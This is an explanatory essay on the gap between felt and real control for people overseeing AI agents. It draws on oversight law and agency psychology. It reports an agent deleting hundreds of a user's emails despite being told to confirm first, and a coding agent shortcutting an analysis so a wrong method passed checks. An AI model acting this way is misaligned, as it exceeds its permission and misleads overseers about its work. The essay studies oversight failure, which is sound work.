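# Do people overseeing AI agents feel more in control than they are?

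## What it means to control an AI agent and to feel in control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent with access to an inbox, a calendar and a payment card can pick the flight, buy the ticket and write to the hotel. The companies that sell agents usually promise that a person stays in charge. That person is the overseer, who approves, monitors, restricts or reviews what the agent does. Often the overseer is also the user, who has to supervise the agent while trying to get something done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centres its critique of current agents on this double role.

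People supervised automated machines before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents, describes what happens when people stop operating a process by hand and supervise a machine that runs it. Their work shifts away from moment-to-moment control and towards tasks before and after the automated run. How much control they feel they have can differ from how much they still have.

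### Four ways to oversee an agent

Suppose someone asks an agent that handles their email and travel bookings to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. They can approve single actions through permission prompts, which are requests to allow or deny one action, such as buying the ticket, before it runs. They can set standing rules in advance that allow, block or require approval for a whole class of actions (read any email, never delete one, ask before spending more than €300). They can watch the agent work and stop it if they see overreach, an action that goes beyond the task, such as answering messages unrelated to the trip. They can also check the finished work by reading the itinerary and the sent mail.

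Real products mix these four kinds of oversight. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork works in a user's files, browser and apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* includes all four: a manual approval mode, limits on folders and websites, advice to watch for tasks that go beyond the request, and advice to review the results of scheduled tasks, which can run while the user is away.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lays out a common shorthand for the person's role: they are "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review overall performance. These labels leave out timing, which matters a great deal. If an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather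 than control". A prompt about the Lisbon ticket is of little use once the airline has taken a non-refundable payment. Checking finished work always carries this risk. The overseer can still correct a draft reply to a client, but can't recall one that the agent has sent.

### Real control

Real control is how much the overseer's decisions change the outcome from what it would have been without the overseer. For an agent, a fairly natural reading of "without the overseer" is that every action goes ahead, as if someone had approved them all.

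For example, an overseer might refuse the agent's proposed Tuesday flight because the conference opens that morning, and get a seat on Monday instead. Had every proposal gone through, they would have arrived half a day late. The overseer caused that difference. Had they clicked "allow" on all forty prompts without reading them, their clicks would have changed nothing. The same baseline of no intervention works for the other kinds of oversight: no rule blocks anything, nobody presses stop, and the overseer accepts the itinerary as it stands.

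A single trip can be misleading, though. If the agent makes no mistakes, a careful overseer and a careless one will both approve everything and get the trip the agent would have arranged anyway. Their results differ when the agent gets the date wrong and only the careful overseer notices. The comparison therefore has to cover a range of tasks, including some that go badly, before anyone can turn it into a number. It also measures only how much the outcome depends on the overseer, so someone who refuses half the bookings at random would appear to have a good deal of control without improving the outcome.

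People can have the power to intervene without using it. Someone who goes to lunch while the agent books a ticket still has that power if the stop button works and they can cancel the ticket until midnight. This seems sensible for a cheap, reversible errand, and it would be odd to call it a loss of control. But the power usually depends on paying at least some attention. A person who never opens the app can't stop a purchase they don't know about, even if the app has a stop button.

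Philosophers and lawyers often ask for more than this, which they call "meaningful human control". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives its two conditions. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. "Tracing" means that one can follow the behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Tracing concerns who can fairly be held responsible for an outcome. An overseer can affect a trip without meeting the tracing condition, for instance by refusing a flight for a confused reason.

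### What real control requires

Passi and Singh followed a computational biology lab whose members test how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, they argue that oversight works only when people know what the system can do and how it fails, can observe what it is doing, can control its behaviour, and can intervene in time to matter. "Control" here is narrower than real control as defined above, and covers the means of directing an agent, such as limiting its tools or requiring confirmation. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

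One of the lab's tasks shows that observing an agent involves checking its steps as well as its answer. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant computing averages for each fly and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they went through the steps.

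Knowledge is a separate matter from seeing. The lab's lead researcher described an error that arises when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label can shift by a single video frame while the code runs cleanly and the plot still looks plausible. Somebody who doesn't know about the counting problem could study that plot all afternoon. (Anyone who has put a flight into a calendar set to the wrong time zone has met a relative of it.)

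The lab members disagreed about how much of the method to write into their instructions to the agent. Sparse instructions left the agent to fill in the method by itself, while full ones risked giving it the solution. Passi and Singh add that spelling out every detail defeats the purpose of delegating. The Lisbon traveller has the same problem on a smaller scale. Asking for "something sensible" leaves nearly every choice to the agent, but writing a page of preferences about airlines, seats and layovers takes longer than booking the flight.

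The lab also had time to examine its agents' work after each run, at its own pace, which most overseers can't do. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take perhaps half an hour to read. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work at all for agents that act at superhuman speed or whose actions nobody can reverse.

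In the agent systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided intervention and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. They attribute this partly to the fact that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from skilled people whose job was to find faults. It shows how oversight fails but not how often, and they did not measure either felt or real control. Still, scientists with full logs at first took the fruit-fly result for a success, so a traveller glancing at an itinerary is probably no more likely to notice a mistake.

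### Felt control

Felt control is how much control the overseer believes or reports having. It can be higher or lower than the control they actually have.

Vendors help keep users' sense of control high. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, published when the product launched in July 2025, tells users "you're always in control" and lists permission requests and ways to interrupt the agent. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, but its 2026 *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* makes nearly the same promise. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* goes further, promising that nothing important happens in a connected tool unless the user approves it. These assurances mostly describe a power to intervene, but whether a user's decisions change anything depends on what that user knows, sees and has time for.

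In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks, and it worked well enough that she came to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then used it on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Instead, it began deleting emails quickly. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that it deleted hundreds. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

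The likely cause was the size of the real inbox, which triggered context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that an agent running out of working memory compresses the earlier part of its session. The instruction to ask first was apparently lost. Nobody measured how much in control Yue felt, so we have to infer it from the trust she described and the access she gave. She did have some real control, because she could intervene from her computer in a way she could not from her phone, though she reached the computer late.

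The table places her case beside three invented ones.

| | High felt control | Low felt control |
|---|---|---|
| **High real control** | The agent shows the flight, date and price before paying. The overseer compares them with the calendar and changes the date, and the agent books the new flight. | The overseer set a spending limit months ago and has forgotten it. They think the agent buys whatever it likes, but the limit blocks a €900 ticket. |
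| **Low real control** | Yue tells the agent to confirm before acting and trusts it with her inbox. It deletes emails without asking, and her phone can't stop it. | The agent replaces a cancelled flight at 3 a.m. with a non-refundable one. The overseer finds out at breakfast and knows they had no say. |

Both kinds of control come in degrees, so the four cells are a simplification. The overseer at breakfast has an accurate feeling of control but poor oversight, so an accurate feeling isn't enough. Feeling too much control leads people to hand over access they would otherwise withhold, or to stop checking too early. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people reviewed an agent's code with about the same confidence on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Feeling too little control also causes problems, though less dramatic ones. A person who believes the stop button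 does nothing won't press it, and one who has forgotten the spending limit may waste an evening rechecking bookings that the limit already covers.

### Why the gap matters

Lawmakers have built a good deal on the overseer. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions (Article 22), and human oversight is the safeguard on which every legal regime in the survey relies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The most detailed version is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In the current text, which European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the overseers must be able to:

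- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

This list is close to Passi and Singh's conditions but leaves out time. It also covers only powers, so an overseer could have all of them and still approve whatever appears on the screen.

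These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the start of Article 14 without changing its wording. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Annex III has eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. An agent that answers one person's email and books their flights would normally fall outside all of them. A version whose maker intends it to sift job applications would be covered, even with a human in charge. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of complying with the high-risk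 rules, so having it does not exempt a system from them.

For ordinary email and travel agents, the vendor's terms and the employer's policy matter more. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they shouldn't expect to validate every command, but that they remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including purchases and sent messages. Dartmouth College repeats this to its staff and students in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. Both positions are defensible, since nobody can read every command and somebody has to answer for the purchases, but together they leave users liable for actions the vendor doesn't expect them to have seen. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the tools they would need for it barely exist. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher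 Madeleine Clare Elish, because they take the blame for failures they were in no position to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

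## How people come to feel that they caused something

Psychologists study felt control as part of the sense of agency, the experience of causing events through one's own actions. Their experiments mostly use simple tasks, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone. None of the experiments described here involved an AI agent, but they are still relevant to overseers because in several, the experimenters set how much influence participants had and then asked them how much they thought they had.

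### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) distinguishes two levels of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective, such as the faint background sense that I am the one typing. The judgement of agency is the considered answer to "did I cause that?", and it also draws on beliefs and knowledge of the situation. The two can conflict. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives the example of someone whose action has an unexpected result. The result doesn't feel like their doing, but they are alone in the room, so they conclude that they must have caused it.

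The feeling of having caused something is hard to study because people barely notice it. According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people notice it mainly when it fails, for instance when an action doesn't unfold as expected. Asking people whether they caused something records their judgement rather than the feeling. The same is true when an overseer fills in a questionnaire about their control over an agent, and their answers may not match what they felt while clicking.

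### The comparator model

The comparator model, which psychologists mostly associate with Chris Frith, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When someone presses the Enter key, it works roughly like this:

1. The person has a goal, and the brain sends a motor command to the muscles.
2. The brain uses a copy of that command, the "efference copy", to predict what the movement will look and feel like.
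3. The finger moves, and sensations arrive from the skin, muscles and eyes.
4. The brain compares the sensations with the prediction. If they match, the person feels that they caused the event. If they don't, it seems to come from somewhere else.

The prediction also lets the brain correct a movement sooner than if it waited for the senses to reveal a mistake. It helps explain why people can't tickle themselves, since a touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker.

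An event can match a person's prediction by accident, though. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes work by Sato and Yasuda in which people felt that they had caused an event they hadn't, because it matched their prediction. They could also attribute unexpected results of their own actions to something else.

The model has trouble with some ordinary cases. The entry on the sense of agency in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, points out that a perfect match between prediction and outcome leaves no difference to signal, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. (Someone who bakes a soufflé enjoys the taste, however well they predicted it.) People also sometimes work out only afterwards that they did something. A newer challenge comes from *Goals rather than predictions determine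 the sense of agency*, which argues that the feeling depends on comparing the outcome with what a person wanted, and that comparing it with what they predicted may be unnecessary. What people want and what they predict usually coincide, but a traveller can correctly predict an itinerary they dislike.

### Binding an action to its effect

One influential experiment tried to measure the feeling of agency without asking about it. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine volunteers watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. The volunteers pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks of trials, when they heard the tone. In other blocks, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the volunteer's hand twitch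 involuntarily, or a sham pulse only made a click. Haggard and colleagues compared all these reports with reports of the same events when each happened alone.

| Event 250 ms before the tone | Shift in that event's perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click of the sham pulse | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

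A voluntary press and its tone seemed about 61 milliseconds closer together than people's reports of each event alone implied, while a twitch and its tone seemed 58 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and colleagues called this shortening of the perceived gap after a voluntary press intentional binding. The effect fits the comparator model fairly well, because only the voluntary press began with the person's own motor command.

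The effect shrank quickly as the delay between key press and tone grew. In a second experiment, twelve students heard the tone 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds after pressing the key. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone seemed to come 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds early, respectively. When the delays varied unpredictably, it seemed 32 milliseconds early at the shortest delay and slightly late at the other two. Nobody asked the volunteers how much control they felt, so this is evidence about perceived timing, and researchers still dispute whether binding measures agency. The delays tested were also far shorter than the forty seconds an agent might spend booking a flight.

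### Apparent mental causation

Daniel Wegner's account starts from thoughts instead of motor commands. Imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves. You look away, look back, have the same thought, and it moves again. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), use this example to argue that you would start to feel you were moving the branch, and that people come to feel they move their own arms in much the same way. A thought seems to cause an event under three conditions:

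- **Priority:** the thought comes shortly before the event.
- **Consistency:** the event fits the thought.
- **Exclusivity:** no other cause is apparent.

If the branch moves before you think of it moving, or you notice a lumberjack shaking it, you no longer feel that you caused the movement. Wegner and Wheatley weren't sure how far ahead of the event the thought could come. They suggested about three seconds if the link between them is perceptual, and up to thirty if it depends on short-term memory.

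Their "I Spy" study tested priority. A student and a confederate posing as another student rested their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty toys. They stopped every thirty seconds or so, and the student rated how far he or she had intended the stop. The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On four trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on the named object thirty, five or one seconds after the student heard the word, or one second before.

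On average, the 51 students rated the forced stops as 52% intended and the stops that the confederate had left to them as 56% intended. They therefore felt almost as much control when the experimenters had taken it away as when they had it. Ratings of forced stops were around 60% when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and around 45% when it came much earlier or just after it.

The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The confederate often couldn't force the stop properly, so there were only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four. The rating scale ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", so students also had no way to report that they had done neither.

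Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, objects that a rise from about 45% to 60% doesn't amount to feeling that one performed the action. He also doubts that the three conditions are enough. His example is Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had lost the sense of where her body was. She learned to move by watching her limbs, so her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she didn't feel like the normal source of her actions. The conditions don't seem necessary either, since a practised musician feels responsible for notes they never consciously planned.

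In *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, Reimer (2020) objects that two people pushing one board are acting jointly, each responding to the other's pushes, and that the students may have taken the question to be about how much their hand had contributed. This is a serious problem for Wegner and Wheatley's larger claim, that the experience of conscious will is an illusion. It is less of a problem for the narrower point that people misjudge their share of an outcome, although part of that 52% was accurate if the students' hands did help with some forced stops. Wegner and Wheatley did check whether hearing a word made students more likely to stop on the object it named when the confederate let them choose the stop, and found no significant effect.

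### Feeling control over someone else's hands

Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman's later study, *Vicarious Agency* (2004), removed the shared board. Each participant stood before a mirror with their arms under a smock while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that the hidden person's hands appeared where the participant's should be. The hidden person followed recorded instructions to wave, make the OK sign and so on, and some participants heard the instructions too. Participants had no real control over the hands, and the researchers measured only how much control participants felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

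In the first experiment, people who heard the instructions averaged 3.00 and those who heard nothing averaged 2.05. The second experiment added a group that heard the wrong instructions. This group averaged 1.77, compared with 2.46 for those who heard the correct instructions and 1.74 for those who heard nothing, so merely hearing a voice made no difference. In the third experiment, people averaged 2.55 when the instructions came three seconds early and 1.71 when they came three seconds late, about the same as when they heard nothing. These results are roughly what priority and consistency would predict.

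The second experiment also measured participants' skin response when the hidden person snapped a rubber band on their own wrist after the movements. Participants who had heard correct instructions responded more strongly than the others, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to people saying what the experimenters wanted. However, the size of a participant's skin response barely correlated with how much control they reported.

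Synofzik and colleagues cite this study as evidence against the comparator model, because people whose arms stay still send no motor command on which to base a prediction. They overstate the result when they describe the participants as feeling "high degrees of agency", since no group averaged above 3 out of 7. Some participants also admitted to small movements under the smock. In the third experiment, asking people to copy the gestures discreetly raised the average to 2.87. People who tapped their legs instead still averaged 2.32, against 1.76 for those with no advance instructions, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

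In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found a similar effect among spectators watching a peer shoot baskets. Spectators who had thought positively about his success beforehand were more likely to feel they had influenced it.

### A magician's forced choice

In the "I Spy" and "helping hands" experiments, someone else made the movements. An overseer is often more like a person who does act, but whose action may not affect the result. Magicians create this situation with a trick called the Criss-Cross force. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) reports three experiments that tested the trick at a university café.

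The card the magician wanted the participant to take started on top of the deck. The participant cut the deck wherever they liked and put the top part on the table, and the magician laid the bottom part across it. A moment later, she lifted the upper pile and told the participant to take "their" card from the top of the pile beneath. This was the original top card, no matter where they had cut. For a comparison group, she laid the top part across the bottom part, so participants got the card they had cut to.

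In the first experiment, with 60 participants, only two of the 30 people in the forced group realised what had happened. The two groups reported similar control over the card, averaging 47 out of 100 overall, with moderate statistical support for there being no difference. They rated their freedom to cut the deck much higher, at 78. Nobody could see the faces of the cards, so even the genuine choice was limited, which may partly explain why the forced one felt no different.

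In the second experiment, with 90 participants, removing the time delay and the misdirection made no detectable difference, and only four people saw through the force. Yet the 91 magicians whom Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed rated these two factors as the most important of eight.

For the third, the researchers numbered the backs of the cards, so all 60 participants could have noticed that they were taking the original top card. Five of the 30 given the usual procedure noticed, as did only 14 of the 30 given a simple cut with no crossed piles. Pailhès and Kuhn think people replace an unfamiliar sequence with the familiar one, in which you cut the deck and get the card you cut to. Many participants later described the events that way.

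Participants who saw through the trick reported less control than those who didn't, so knowing how the outcome came about affected the rating. But the ratings were noisy. Some people gave low scores because the magician had told them which card to take or because they couldn't see its face, and Pailhès and Kuhn concede that their question may not have been the best one.

### Combining the signals

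Synofzik and colleagues argue that the comparator model may explain the feeling of agency but not the judgement, and that Wegner's account may explain the judgement but not the feeling. The inference Wegner describes would also come too late to help the brain distinguish its own movements from other events, and even crickets can distinguish sounds they make from sounds they don't.

Their alternative is cue integration, which Moore and others have also developed. The brain combines several signals, including motor predictions, earlier thoughts, what the person sees and what they believe, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The idea comes from research on perception, where reliability usually means low variance and a signal's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. If a motor prediction has a variance of 1 and a visual signal has a variance of 4, the motor prediction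 gets 80% of the weight. If the motor prediction's variance rises to 16, its share falls to 20% and the visual signal gets the other 80%.

Some findings fit cue integration well. The OECS entry describes an experiment by Moore and Haggard in which pressing a key produced a tone either usually or less often. When the tone was likely, people perceived the press as later, closer to when the tone usually came, even on trials without a tone, which suggests prediction. When the tone was less likely, this shift appeared only if the tone sounded, so people must have revised the timing afterwards. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of ageing and agency, also treats the two older accounts as complementary. But unless researchers measure beforehand how reliable each signal is, they can make cue integration fit almost any result by adjusting the weights.

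### What this implies for clicking "approve"

Suppose the travel agent asks to buy a €240 ticket to Lisbon for Monday. The overseer clicks "approve", and a confirmation for that flight appears. The analysis below is an inference from the three accounts, because none of the experiments above tested overseers.

The comparator model predicts a clear feeling of agency over the click, because the button responds as expected. It predicts a weaker feeling of agency over the ticket purchase, because the command to move a finger contains no information about the purchase. Repeated approvals might teach the overseer what normally follows a click, and so extend the feeling to the purchase. Madary (2022), in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*, argues that guidelines for apps already encourage the predictability and ease of use that produce a sense of agency, even when users are only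 reacting to the screen. A permission prompt that always looks the same and responds instantly would probably produce a sense of agency too.

On Wegner's account, the approval prompt has the same role as the word "swan" in "I Spy". It makes the overseer think of a purchase a few seconds before the purchase happens. This satisfies priority and consistency, but the agent is an obvious rival cause. Felt control should therefore be lower when the screen shows the agent searching and comparing fares than when the overseer sees only their own click and the ticket. It should also be lower if the overseer approves without reading, or if the confirmation comes an hour later.

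Under cue integration, how much an overseer feels they caused a result depends on what other cues they have. Their finger movement is a reliable guide to whether they clicked but a poor guide to who brought about the booking, so they would probably rely more on the result and their background beliefs. A vendor's assurance that "you're always in control" should then most influence people who can't follow what the agent is doing.

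On all three accounts, the overseer can feel in control without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Moore mentions that most pedestrian crossing buttons in New York do nothing because the lights run on timers, and that people seldom notice. An "approve" button that isn't connected to the agent could feel just as effective, provided the agent did what the overseer expected. Even if the button works, the overseer can't learn from seeing a good ticket arrive whether they would have refused a bad one.

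On both the comparator model and Wegner's account, overseers could feel less agency over a purchase they prevented than over one they approved, even though refusing changes more. If an overseer turns down a €900 ticket, there may be no confirmation and no visible event to match the thought they had.

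## Why people overestimate their control over outcomes

Games of chance are useful for studying felt control because players cannot influence the outcome, so any belief that they do is mistaken. Psychologists call overestimating one's influence on an outcome the illusion of control. The term comes from Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which defines it slightly differently, as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. Someone who feels lucky may fit only Langer's definition, because they expect to win but do not think they influence the draw.

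### Langer's lotteries

Ellen Langer thought that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. Across six studies, she added four features of skill games to games of pure luck: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

In the best-known study, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 of them choose their ticket and gave each of the other 26 a ticket matching one that a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, she asked the workers how much they would sell their tickets back for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96, according to *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021).

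In another lottery, Langer tested familiarity by printing either letters or unfamiliar symbols on the tickets. To test involvement, she gave some people their three lottery numbers on successive days and others all three at once. She then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Those who had received their numbers gradually were more confident of winning, and 64% of them kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

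These people had no real control, but the resale price and the refusal to swap don't directly measure how much control they felt. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that the choosers may have liked the player they picked, or may have expected to feel worse if they gave up a ticket they had chosen and it won. Either reason would raise the price even if the choosers didn't think the ticket was more likely to win.

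### Does choosing create the illusion?

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the lottery result. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber. They tried to replicate Langer's finding and a related one in four experiments and failed each time. Clark and Wohl describe similar difficulties in Robert Ladouceur's early gambling research, which used coin tosses and dice.

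Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants, initially expecting the effect of choosing to be robust. In the first seven, which used lotteries, choosing made no detectable difference. In one, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people who received random numbers. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50.

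A null result like this could mean the measures were too crude, so the researchers also tested a lottery in which choosing really helped. When some numbers had better odds than others, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet 18. Choosing therefore raised bets only when it gave people real control.

An effect did appear when participants guessed which of several identical boxes held a prize. With three boxes, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while those who didn't choose gave theirs 32.1%. But most people gave every box the same chance, and the difference came from a minority who favoured one box. Two further experiments, which asked for estimates before or after the choice, indicated that these people had favoured the box from the start and picked it for that reason, so choosing had not created the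 belief.

Clark and Wohl accept this result but doubt that it damages Langer's broader idea. People who pick lottery numbers often use family birthdays or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so beliefs about special numbers guide real choices too. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can strengthen a sense that the game involves more than chance. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) go further and suggest that gambling researchers may have overemphasised active choice compared with passive superstition.

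Evidence is mixed on whether physical involvement makes people overestimate their control. *Let me take the wheel* (Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues, 2016) cites a field study in which craps players bet more often, and staked more, when they threw the dice themselves. In a laboratory study of roulette, people bet more when they threw the ball than when a croupier did. But *Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) compared two versions of a risk-taking task, one of which let people control how the uncertainty was resolved, and found no evidence of an illusion of control.

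A related finding by Langer and Roth has held up better. They reported that people who win early in a series of chance events come to think they are good at predicting them. Eben and colleagues (2023) reproduced this online with coin tosses in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*. The effect was smaller than expected, according to FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications.

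### Contingency

Nothing a ticket holder does can affect a fair draw. In most of life an action might help, and people have to work out from experience whether it does. They need to compare what happens when they act with what happens when they don't. Contingency, written ΔP, is the difference between the two:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose the traveller from earlier takes 40 trips and, for 20 of them, ends the request to the agent with "please double-check the dates".

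| | Correct bookings | Wrong bookings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line added | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Line left off | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Here ΔP = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The line made no difference, even though a correct booking followed it 15 times. If 90% of the bookings with the line had been correct, ΔP would have been 0.15. A negative ΔP would mean that bookings went wrong more often with the line than without it.

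ΔP estimates how much real control one repeated action gives over an outcome, because it compares what happens with the action to what happens without it. The comparison is fair only if the trips with the line are otherwise similar to the trips without it. A traveller who adds the line only to complicated trips could see a ΔP of zero even though the line helps, because those trips were more likely to go wrong anyway. Experimenters avoid this problem by programming the outcomes themselves, so they know how much the outcome really depends on the action.

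### Frequent successes and frequent acting

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested how accurately students judged their control over a green light. On each trial, students decided whether to press a button, and then the light either came on or didn't. Afterwards they estimated how much control they'd had. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often regardless of what they did, or when they wanted it to come on.

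Depressed students gave more accurate estimates, which made the study famous as evidence that depressed people see the world more realistically. That result did not hold up in a later study co-authored by the psychologist Don Moore, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. The effect of frequent outcomes has held up much better.

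Tobias-Webb and colleagues gave a version of the task to 78 Cambridge undergraduates. Each student did four blocks of 40 trials, pressing a space bar or not, and rated their control over a light bulb from 0 to 100. The real contingency was zero throughout. In some blocks they won five pence whenever the bulb lit up, and in others they lost five pence whenever it didn't. Their average ratings were:

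| | Bulb lit on 25% of trials | Bulb lit on 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Winning money when it lit | 15.1 | 43.1 |
| Losing money when it didn't | 8.9 | 34.6 |

Students who earned money from a bulb that usually lit up felt they had over 40% control over it, though they had none. How often the bulb lit up affected their sense of control more than whether they were winning money or avoiding losses.

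Acting often also leads people to overestimate their control. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their own experiments, many of which ask people to play a doctor who sees one patient after another. Some patients take a drug, and some recover. When the drug makes no difference, people judge it more effective if 75% of the patients take it than if 25% do, especially when recovery is common. In the light-bulb task, students who pressed the space bar more often tended to claim more control, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.23).

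A likely reason is that people notice when they act and the outcome is good more than they notice the other combinations of action and outcome. If the traveller adds the line to 32 of the 40 requests, and the success rate is still 75% with or without it, they will see 24 correct bookings follow it instead of 15. ΔP is still zero, but they now have only eight trips without the line, six of them correct, as evidence that it was unnecessary. If they add it every time, they have nothing to compare with and can't calculate ΔP.

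People can overestimate their control without flattering themselves. Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013) note in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* that similar illusions appear when participants ask someone else to roll the dice, or hear that someone took a fake medicine and felt better. Matute and colleagues also suspect that some experiments have mistaken the effect of other factors for that of personal involvement. For example, a person who decides when to give a drug may give it more often than an observer sees it given.

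The illusion can also change what people do. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), researchers varied how often a bulb lit up, and people rated their control higher when it lit up more often. Those who felt more control then kept going longer as the rewards shrank. Persistence is useful if the action works but wastes effort if it doesn't.

### Illusions without a biased judge

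Reading the evidence well may also lead people to mistakenly believe they are in control. Actions and outcomes sometimes coincide by chance, and a person who notices these coincidences will sometimes see control where there is none. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) tested this with 48 adults.

Participants wore glasses that hid their hands from view and moved one hand in a circle for about two seconds while watching a dot on a screen. The dot followed their hand on half of the 300 trials and replayed a roughly circular movement from an earlier trial on the other half. After each trial, participants said whether they had controlled the dot. They said yes on 88% of the trials where they had control and on 36% of those where they didn't. Overall, they said yes on 62% of trials, although they knew they had control on only half.

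Participants were more likely to claim control of a replayed movement by mistake when it happened to resemble their own. For each person, Yon and colleagues fitted a curve that predicted the probability of claiming control from how closely the two movements matched. They then used the curves to simulate answers for new pairs of movements. The simulated answers still claimed control too readily, although the curves contained no built-in preference for doing so. This suggests that the mistake may not come from a general tendency to claim control.

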